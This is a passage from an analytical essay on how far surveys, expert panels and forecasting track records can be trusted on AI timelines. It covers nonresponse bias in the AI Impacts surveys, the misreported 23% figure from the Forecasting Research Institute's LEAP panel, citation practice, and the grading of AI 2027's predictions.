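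If these answers are right that there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance that vastly superhuman AI follows within 30 years, there is roughly a 30% chance that both happen, which would mean superintelligence by 2077. The full probability is higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2047 and still lead to superintelligence by 2077. The same calculation using the date for full automation gives 30% by 2146. These estimates are crude, because fewer than 300 people answered each question about what follows HLMI, while many more answered about its date. Still, the answers don't support the claim that most AI researchers think superintelligence is likely within the next two or three decades.

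The question about the intelligence explosion is hard to interpret. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Someone could rate it as likely to be correct because they think such an acceleration is possible, while still doubting that it will happen.

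Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier, but the table shows that they hardly changed their views on what would come next. That is roughly how they should have reacted, since ChatGPT was much stronger evidence about how soon HLMI will come than about what will follow it. The medians may also miss some changes in opinion, because one of the questions offered only broad bands such as 41–60%.

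More recent studies have surveyed forecasters directly about faster progress. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. A threefold speed-up is much less than an intelligence explosion requires, but the rise suggests that the superforecasters' doubts were partly about whether AI would get good enough at research, and that evidence on this point could change their minds.

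The Forecasting Research Institute panel also saw some chance of much bigger changes. Level 10 on its ten-point scale is an event like the rise of humans. Experts gave an average chance of 11% that AI will have an impact on that scale by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. These probabilities are too low to call such an impact likely, though they are very high for an event of that size.

### Who answers and who doesn't

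About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results could be badly wrong, however large the sample.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), is one of those who declined to take part. He read the questions and told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He thinks asking for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many researchers reacted as he did, the sample would lean towards people who take that idea seriously, and they may well expect powerful AI sooner than those who declined.

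Paul Christiano tried to estimate the effect of nonresponse bias in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose that 30% of researchers give a 90% chance of HLMI by a certain year and the other 70% give it a 10% chance. The average across the field is 34%. If the first group is twice as likely to reply, it makes up 46% of the sample and the average rises to 47%. A moderate response bias could therefore make an outcome that researchers on average consider unlikely look about as likely as not.

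Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know they would face questions about extinction. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. In 2022, Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and the response rates didn't differ systematically.

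Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disaster as everyone else, 5%, which is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the number. Grace also considers whether the organisers might want to please their funders, and answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find. Much of it goes on paying respondents to reduce bias, and spending about $100,000 on this would make little sense if the funders wanted biased results.

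Most of these checks concern the questions about extinction, though, and a sample that is sound on those questions may still be skewed on the dates. Correcting for the clearest bias reported in the FAQ would make the combined date a little earlier. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Accounting for Dietterich's objection would make the date later by an unknown amount, and there is very little evidence on how many people share that objection. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Of the twelve who answered, two gave reasons that included not wanting to encourage what they thought such surveys lead to.

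Even a survey that every AI researcher answered could overstate how fast AI will progress, because people who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it. Sarma and colleagues list this problem among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

Other surveys of researchers also have weaknesses. A University College London team questioned 4,260 people in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out. Grace puts the survey's response rate at 4% and complains that the team didn't clearly explain how it chose whom to ask. The survey's wording had an advantage, however, because the team asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and let people bring up extinction themselves. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*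 describes the answers as telling "a very different story" from the warnings of the best-known researchers. The two results can both be right, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it but otherwise worry more about misinformation.

### Whether researchers can forecast

Even if a survey had no bias and recorded exactly what AI researchers think, the researchers could still be wrong. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as anyone knows, in forecasting, and that experts in many fields have done badly at predicting their own. The answers also vary so much that most of them must be far from the truth. The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but only if the errors go in different directions. If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging preserves it. Todd (2026), in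 *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that this is roughly what happened over the past 18 months.

Framing effects add to the doubt. In one experiment that critics often cite, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI as almost a million times lower when they had first seen examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace thinks this is a single extreme result that nobody has replicated, and it probably matters less for dates, because respondents who give even odds by 2047 aren't confused about tiny probabilities. But the difference between 17 and 34 years comes from the researchers' own survey, whose respondents work with numbers for a living.

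An average can also hide disagreements between groups who have seen different things. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

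That split has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers work with unreleased models and can see how much of their own work AI is doing, so they may know more. But people who expect an explosion also have more reason to join the companies that might cause one, and they may find it harder to doubt the idea once their colleagues believe it and the value of their shares depends on it. The interviews can't show which explanation matters more, and twenty-five people are far too few to estimate what proportion of the field holds either view. Interviews can, however, record people's reasons, which a survey of thousands mostly can't, and other people can check those reasons. The interviewees' most common fears were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. If the second fear comes true, academics will find it increasingly hard to judge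 whether the company researchers are right about the rest.

Sceptics often cite a survey for a report that the AAAI published in 2025. It had 475 respondents, mostly academics, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches to AI was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many academics doubted the companies' strategy as they understood it. But the question was about a method, not a date, so a respondent who expected somebody to find a better method by 2030 would have given the same answer as one who expected AGI to take a century. It also isn't obvious which of the techniques companies have added since would count as "current approaches".

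### How much a survey should change a forecast

Surveys are most useful as evidence about opinion. They clearly show that some people who work in AI take extremely powerful AI seriously, which could be denied before the surveys existed. AI Impacts defends its work on these grounds, arguing that even unreliable guesses can show that an assumed consensus doesn't exist. The results also refute exaggerations on the other side, such as the claim that the field agrees superintelligence is only a few years away.

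Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% said that faster progress would. Researchers may have changed their minds, but the two results do not establish this, because different organisers asked different people a different question. A new survey would have to repeat the 2023 question to show a change.

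The surveys are weak evidence about dates and justify only a small likelihood ratio. Someone who starts from Davidson's 13% chance of AGI by 2060 would move to 23% with a ratio of 2, or to 31% with a ratio of 3. A much higher ratio is hard to defend because a change of wording can double the forecast waiting time or move the forecast date 69 years later.

Someone who has already looked at the progress of AI should adjust their view even less in response to a survey. Most researchers form their expectations by watching the same models and test results as everyone else, so treating their opinions as additional evidence partly double-counts what that person has already seen. The exception is a respondent who knows something that isn't public. A few company researchers explaining what they have seen might therefore be stronger evidence than another thousand anonymous answers, if outsiders could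 check what they said.

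## Tracing a claim to its source

People need to know where a finding about AI came from before they can weigh it. Whoever makes the claim is primarily responsible for citing the source, mainly because that person can do it most easily. A writer who states that most AI researchers expect AGI by a certain year presumably read it somewhere and can give the reference in a minute. Without the reference, every reader who wants to check the claim has to search separately, and a reader who finds nothing can't tell whether the source doesn't exist or the search missed it.

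A missing citation gives readers a reason not to rely on a claim yet, but it isn't evidence against the claim, since the writer may have an excellent source and have forgotten to mention it. Once the writer supplies a source, anyone who still rejects the claim has to explain what is wrong with it. People who know something from unpublished work inside a company can't always supply a source, but they can at least explain why.

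A citation should lead to the primary source, the study, dataset or statement where the finding first appears, because words tend to drop out each time someone retells the finding. The source also has to support the claim as worded, since a genuine study on the right subject may support only a weaker or different claim. In the best-documented recent case, the people who produced a finding misdescribed it themselves.

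### Votes reported as probabilities

On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results of its expert panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the panel in full in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). According to the announcement, the average expert saw "a 23% chance of a 'rapid' AI progress scenario" by 2030 and a 28% chance of a slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute contrasted the 23% with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

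The panel, known as LEAP, had answered a different question, and the 23% was a forecast of how its own members would vote. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated, for the end of 2030, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made the first public objection on 14 November, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, but it concerned a different problem. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious. In that scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and thought that offering it as the minimum could push people's answers upwards. The software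 part of this complaint soon became outdated, since AI could often finish far larger jobs by 2026. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that anyone who expected less could still choose it as the best match. But the author agreed that the report should have mentioned the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

On 20 November Bouchard raised the more serious problem, that nobody had asked the panel for a probability. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, for example, it doesn't follow that Biden has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard couldn't convince the institute and passed the argument on to titotal, a pseudonymous writer who had a bigger reputation and knew more mathematics.

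titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* identifies three different questions in the report. The main text reports the chance that progress would be rapid, while a footnote describes the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey question was what share of the panel would choose it.

The chance that progress will be rapid can be very different from the chance that a panel will choose "rapid". For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

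The best answer about the panel's share depends on the scoring rule as well. Suppose the same person expects 49 out of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 if it isn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That is about 20 people, or 35%. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the likelier outcome, 11 people, or about a fifth of the panel. (At one point titotal gives 13 people instead of 11, but the results only work with 11.)

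Inferring a respondent's beliefs from the published figure is no easier. The table shows what someone who answered 23% might believe about AI, if they understood the question and the scoring perfectly.

| Share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected to choose it otherwise | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
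| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The institute's original wording is suitable for someone who expects the whole panel to be right, but modest doubts about the panel's judgment can change the result severalfold.

Many panellists probably didn't understand the question well. With the scenarios, it ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered it, admitted to misreading it. As titotal points out, nobody can now tell which question the panellists thought they were answering. So even if the report's description is corrected, the 23% still won't be good evidence of what experts believe about AI.

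The institute corrected its announcement on 25 November and had also revised the report by 2 December. In the revised text, the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute still defended asking about the panel's votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the votes and check who forecast them well. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also thought critics were making too much of one question, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings.

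That is fair, and titotal accepts that the other 17 questions may be fine. But only a handful of them concerned general AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute had used this one twice in its announcement. As a remedy, titotal suggests asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding a separate question that the institute can score. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel when a rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer to what most readers want to know.

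People had used the wrong figure to support opposite arguments. It made experts look more cautious than company leaders, but Mathers had also quoted it to persuade Bouchard, who saw almost no chance of AGI in the next few years, to take the possibility more seriously. Mathers largely withdrew that argument once the mistake was clear. An automatically generated summary below the corrected announcement still contains the old reading, that experts give "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress. Anyone who cites a revised document should therefore mention which version they mean.

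### Accurate quotations that mislead

Someone can copy a number correctly and still misreport a survey. "AI researchers give a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047" is a reasonable summary of one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but it leaves out the question about occupations, for which the 50% date was 2116. The dates for a 10% chance also differ, at 2027 and 2037. Where Grace and colleagues give the 2047 date, they also direct readers to a comparison of the two questions. A writer who read the original has little excuse for leaving out the second question, while one who relied on a news story may never have heard of it.

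A sceptic who quotes only 2116 makes the same mistake. Bouchard gives both dates but attributes the gap to "essentially just" changing the word "tasks" to "occupations", overlooking the other differences between the questions.

A title can also overstate the evidence. In May 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that the tables had turned on AI sceptics. Its author discussed four kinds of evidence: Cotra's biological anchors, METR's measurements of task length, the revenue of AI companies, and expert surveys. The author thought the anchors relied too heavily on theory to be solid evidence, and wrote that some surveys put a transformed economy many decades away. Bouchard objected in the comments that this left only two of the four supporting the title.

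The objection applies to the title more than to the argument. The author concluded only that sceptics could no longer dismiss short or medium timelines as speculation, and was right to include evidence that pointed the other way. The author's description of the survey is a bigger problem. The economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 on the assumption that AI would progress rapidly until 2030. They were forecasting what powerful AI would do to the economy, so their answers don't show when they expected it to arrive. As another commenter noticed, someone who expected AGI in 2030 could give the same answer. The author also described a fall in labour force participation from 61% to 55% as "only slightly" down. A reader replied that the rate had stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s.

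Summaries can lose the reasons behind a forecast. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment criticised a blog post in which the Forecasting Research Institute had summarised its own report that February. ForecastBench tests AI forecasts against a score that superforecasters achieved in 2024. In the post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median date for AI to beat that score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

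The full report included a passage that the institute left out of the summary. Many forecasters thought the test favoured AI, for instance because it had so many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. One respondent also pointed out that the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually pass by luck. This effect can be large. Suppose four systems enter each time, and each has a 2% chance of a lucky pass. Over a year that makes 104 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^104, or about 88%. (The true figure would be lower, because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together.)

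Good Judgment is right that predicting an AI win on this test is different from predicting that AI will forecast better than the best people. But it exaggerates when it says the report tells "a very different story" from the summary. The institute wrote, in the passage Good Judgment quotes, that "the significance of that achievement is debated", and superforecasters did give the earliest date. The institute's fault was to mention the debate without explaining it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's progress, but readers can check its quotations against the report.

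### What "most experts" believe

Sceptics often appeal to a majority of experts, and their claims need the same checks. A common source is the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports this result accurately and adds that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is broader than the finding. Replacing "current approaches" with "language models" is defensible, because language models are one of those approaches. Leaving out "scaling up" changes the meaning more, since someone who doubts scaling may still expect a new method to work. "Most AI researchers" is also a lot to infer from such a small, mainly academic sample. The AAAI project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025,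 so by late 2026 its survey could only show what respondents had thought at that time.

Bouchard, who has often cited this survey, admits to using the same shorthand about language models. In 2025 Bouchard went further and wrote that the majority of AI experts thought AGI was probably at least 20 years away. The AAAI survey can't support that claim because it didn't ask for a date. The AI Impacts survey supports it on one wording of the question (34 years to a 50% chance) but not on the other (17 years). After the dispute over the panel, Bouchard began to doubt whether the AI Impacts survey was worth citing.

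In May 2026 Bouchard made a similar claim, though a hedged one, that very few economists, financial analysts or people who invest for a living thought language models would lead to AGI within a decade. Bouchard cited no survey, but argued that investors seemed to value Anthropic as if its revenue growth would slow sharply. This is some evidence about investors, though they could expect slower growth for many reasons, and hardly any about economists. The claim may well be true, but it is as unsupported as the ones Bouchard criticises.

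An accurate statement about the typical expert can hide wide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. "Experts think it more likely than not" would correctly summarize the median but leave out this spread.

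### Whether peer review would help

Bouchard also makes a broader charge in the discussion below *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (Bouchard, 2025). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Bouchard wrote that very little of the movement's research on AGI would meet the standards of a reputable peer-reviewed journal, and that the research that did meet them made much narrower claims than people in the movement believed.

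The first part of this is a prediction about what reviewers would do, and Bouchard offered no reviews or editors' decisions to support it. Somebody could test it by sending reviewers a mixture of these reports and published papers without saying which were which. Counting rejections wouldn't be enough, because editors also reject papers for reasons other than quality. An economist who co-wrote a paper on AI, economic growth and existential risk reported that conference audiences received it well, but that journals rejected it seven times without sending it for review. The paper may have been weak, or the editors may have disliked the subject.

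Bouchard has a better case for thinking that review would make authors moderate their claims. A reviewer who compared the panel's 23% with the question on page 104 could have caught the error before anyone quoted it, but could easily have missed it, as titotal did until Bouchard pointed it out. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight guesses that peer-reviewed papers contain ten to a hundred times as many mistakes as people generally realise. Reviewers are likely to miss some mistakes, dynomight argues, because they usually come from the same community as the authors and share its ideas of what counts as an error.

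People who publish outside journals can reply that peer review is too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three or four months, a paper that spends a year in review will describe models limited to tasks an eighth to a sixteenth as long as those the latest models can complete. That is a good reason to publish measurements quickly, but it doesn't excuse a confusing survey question or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, which are flaws whichever models are current.

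They can also point out that open criticism worked. Bouchard's first objection appeared four days after the institute's announcement, and the institute corrected the announcement eleven days later, much faster than most journals correct errors. But this depended on a volunteer who read the survey question closely and then found a more persuasive ally. Nobody had to check the other questions as closely, and titotal didn't have time to. Readers who saw the 23% in the first two weeks may also never have heard about the correction.

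Authors can get some of the benefits of both by publishing immediately and paying outside specialists to review the work in public. The Unjournal commissions such reviews, mostly of working papers. It publishes all of them, even the highly critical ones, according to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*. Bouchard has suggested using it for studies of AI progress that their authors are unlikely to submit to a journal, and once paid roughly $400 to $500 for a review of a company's paper. At that price, an organisation that surveys hundreds of experts could easily afford to have someone compare its main findings with the questions it asked.

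## What past forecasting accuracy is worth

The obvious way to judge how far to trust a forecaster is to check whether their earlier forecasts came true. This is hard to do with forecasts of superintelligence, because most of their dates are years away and some of their probabilities are tiny.

### Testing a small probability

One of Bouchard's two forecasters gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving within a decade, and the other gives it a 0.002% chance. If it doesn't arrive, both can say they were right, so the 2% claim looks impossible to refute.

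But if superintelligence arrives, the first forecast will have given it a thousand times the probability that the second did, which would be almost conclusive evidence that the first was better. Bolder forecasts are also easier to refute. If one person gives superintelligence a 95% chance of arriving within a decade, another gives it 2%, and it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the person who said 2% by a likelihood ratio of about 20. So the claim that superintelligence is likely by a given date is much easier to test than the claim that it has a small chance.

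Forecasts of small probabilities can be tested in large sets. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and a rival gives each of them 0.002%. If none of the events happens, that outcome was about 7.5 times as likely under the rival's forecasts. If two or three happen, the rival's probabilities were almost certainly too low.

Superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can collect 100 such outcomes. But forecasters can predict the steps that should come before it. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments should improve the forecasts as well as test them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that experts judge best when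 they quickly learn whether they were right, and that most people who predict human-level AI never learn this.

Some forecasts are conditional, which makes them harder to score. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If governments or companies slow AI down and a milestone comes late, people will have to settle how much of the delay was deliberate before they can score the forecast.

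### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far of who can foresee AI progress is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

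| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

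Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. If someone had thought the superforecasters were four times as likely as the experts to be right about AI, the gold medal would reduce those odds to 4 to 3.7, or nearly even. That is a real change, but it hardly vindicates the experts, who had also thought the result very unlikely.

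Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which is far too high because the outcomes weren't independent. Faster progress in the same kind of model raised all the scores.

The climate forecasts are another reason for caution about the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50, and experts had expected $3.50. Experts overestimated by a factor of 60 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

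Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. As individuals, neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

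The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were also close to zero. So the tournament doesn't support the idea that people who forecast the near future well favour one side of the argument about extinction. These correlations don't directly test views on when superintelligence will arrive, since someone can expect it soon and think it will be safe.

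One question about dates will resolve in 2030, when the institute checks whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1, because both groups thought a no was likely.

An earlier contest produced a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues recount that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and that both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities came closer to how often things happened, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback helped the people who knew the field, which is some reason to give them more weight on questions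 of this kind.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd scored a range of forecasts, including his own, against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
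|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

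Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal amounts when they were rising by equal multiples. On that pattern, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than from 10% to 12%.

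His comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, they cover a single period of unusually fast progress, and the same improvements in AI affect several of them. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Epoch AI reviewed a more systematic set of forecasts, in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on four of five tests. On FrontierMath they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (they expected 62% and the result was 82%), and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified, a software-fixing test (88% and 80.9%). They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies,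 expecting $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public worry about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

People with early dates for HLMI predicted FrontierMath scores more accurately than the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters. This group also did better than Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel. He made his forecast in August 2025, months after the group made its own, yet he expected AI to score less at the end of 2026 than the group had expected for the end of 2025.

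Within the group, however, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate overall, and the small gap in favour of those who expected it later could easily have been chance. This comparison is more relevant to superintelligence than the tournament's result on extinction, because it relates accuracy to beliefs about dates. It suggests that a good record on one-year forecasts is only weak evidence for or against anyone's forecast of HLMI.

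### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. The previous year's estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, as reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the predicted date moved slightly later as the event approached.

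Less than two years after the 2024 survey, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer has checked the proof. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) covered the result in September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, and Williams notes that others have independently verified it.

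Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. Someone who gives even odds over 30 years and spreads the risk evenly gives about a 4% chance to the first 21 months. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. One such miss could be bad luck, but there were many others in the same direction, so luck is a poor explanation.

Few people foresaw this progress. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but a single success doesn't show much skill, because somebody has usually predicted any given surprise.

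In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could put a date on. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from plenty of work and money, from "insight", which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People can often predict grind quite well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict insight. Armstrong and Sotala took the hypothesis's age as a hint that a proof wasn't close. They were right that the date was hard to predict, but the proof came sooner than almost anyone expected. Sceptics who argue that superintelligence needs unpredictable new ideas should therefore be wary of concluding that it is far away, because those ideas could also come soon.

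### AI 2027's record

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions for specific dates, so the project can grade it as those dates pass.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions, such as that of impressive but unreliable AI agents, matched what happened.

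The authors use the pace to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives about 33 months after. At 65% of that speed, these would take about 32 and 51 months, moving them to the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The authors then added more time because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. The calculation depends on the assumption that one number can describe the pace of very different things. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the figure from 65% to 75%, and the median was 84%.

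In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the project had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. Its biggest error was about how much AI would matter to the public, which hadn't changed in the survey it had chosen. It had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by the middle of 2026, but saw no sign of this. The scenario's forecast of the largest company's revenue was too low, at $38 billion a year for September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

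Three months later, the speed of progress had surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They had lengthened their timelines during 2025 and started shortening them again in early 2026.

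People should revise forecasts when they learn something new, but frequent revisions make a record harder to judge. Readers could credit the group with *AI 2027*, which predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, or fault it for the August model, which predicted much slower progress than occurred. A fair assessment would score every version from its publication date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. One good scenario could be luck, because many people write them and readers remember the ones that come true, but luck is a less likely explanation for two by the same person.

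Still, all the predictions graded so far come before the part of *AI 2027* that most people doubt. Its account of 2025 and 2026 is mostly about better products, more revenue and more chips. In the scenario, automated research doesn't produce superintelligence until 2027, and a correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is very little evidence that this will happen.

### Predictions that ran too fast

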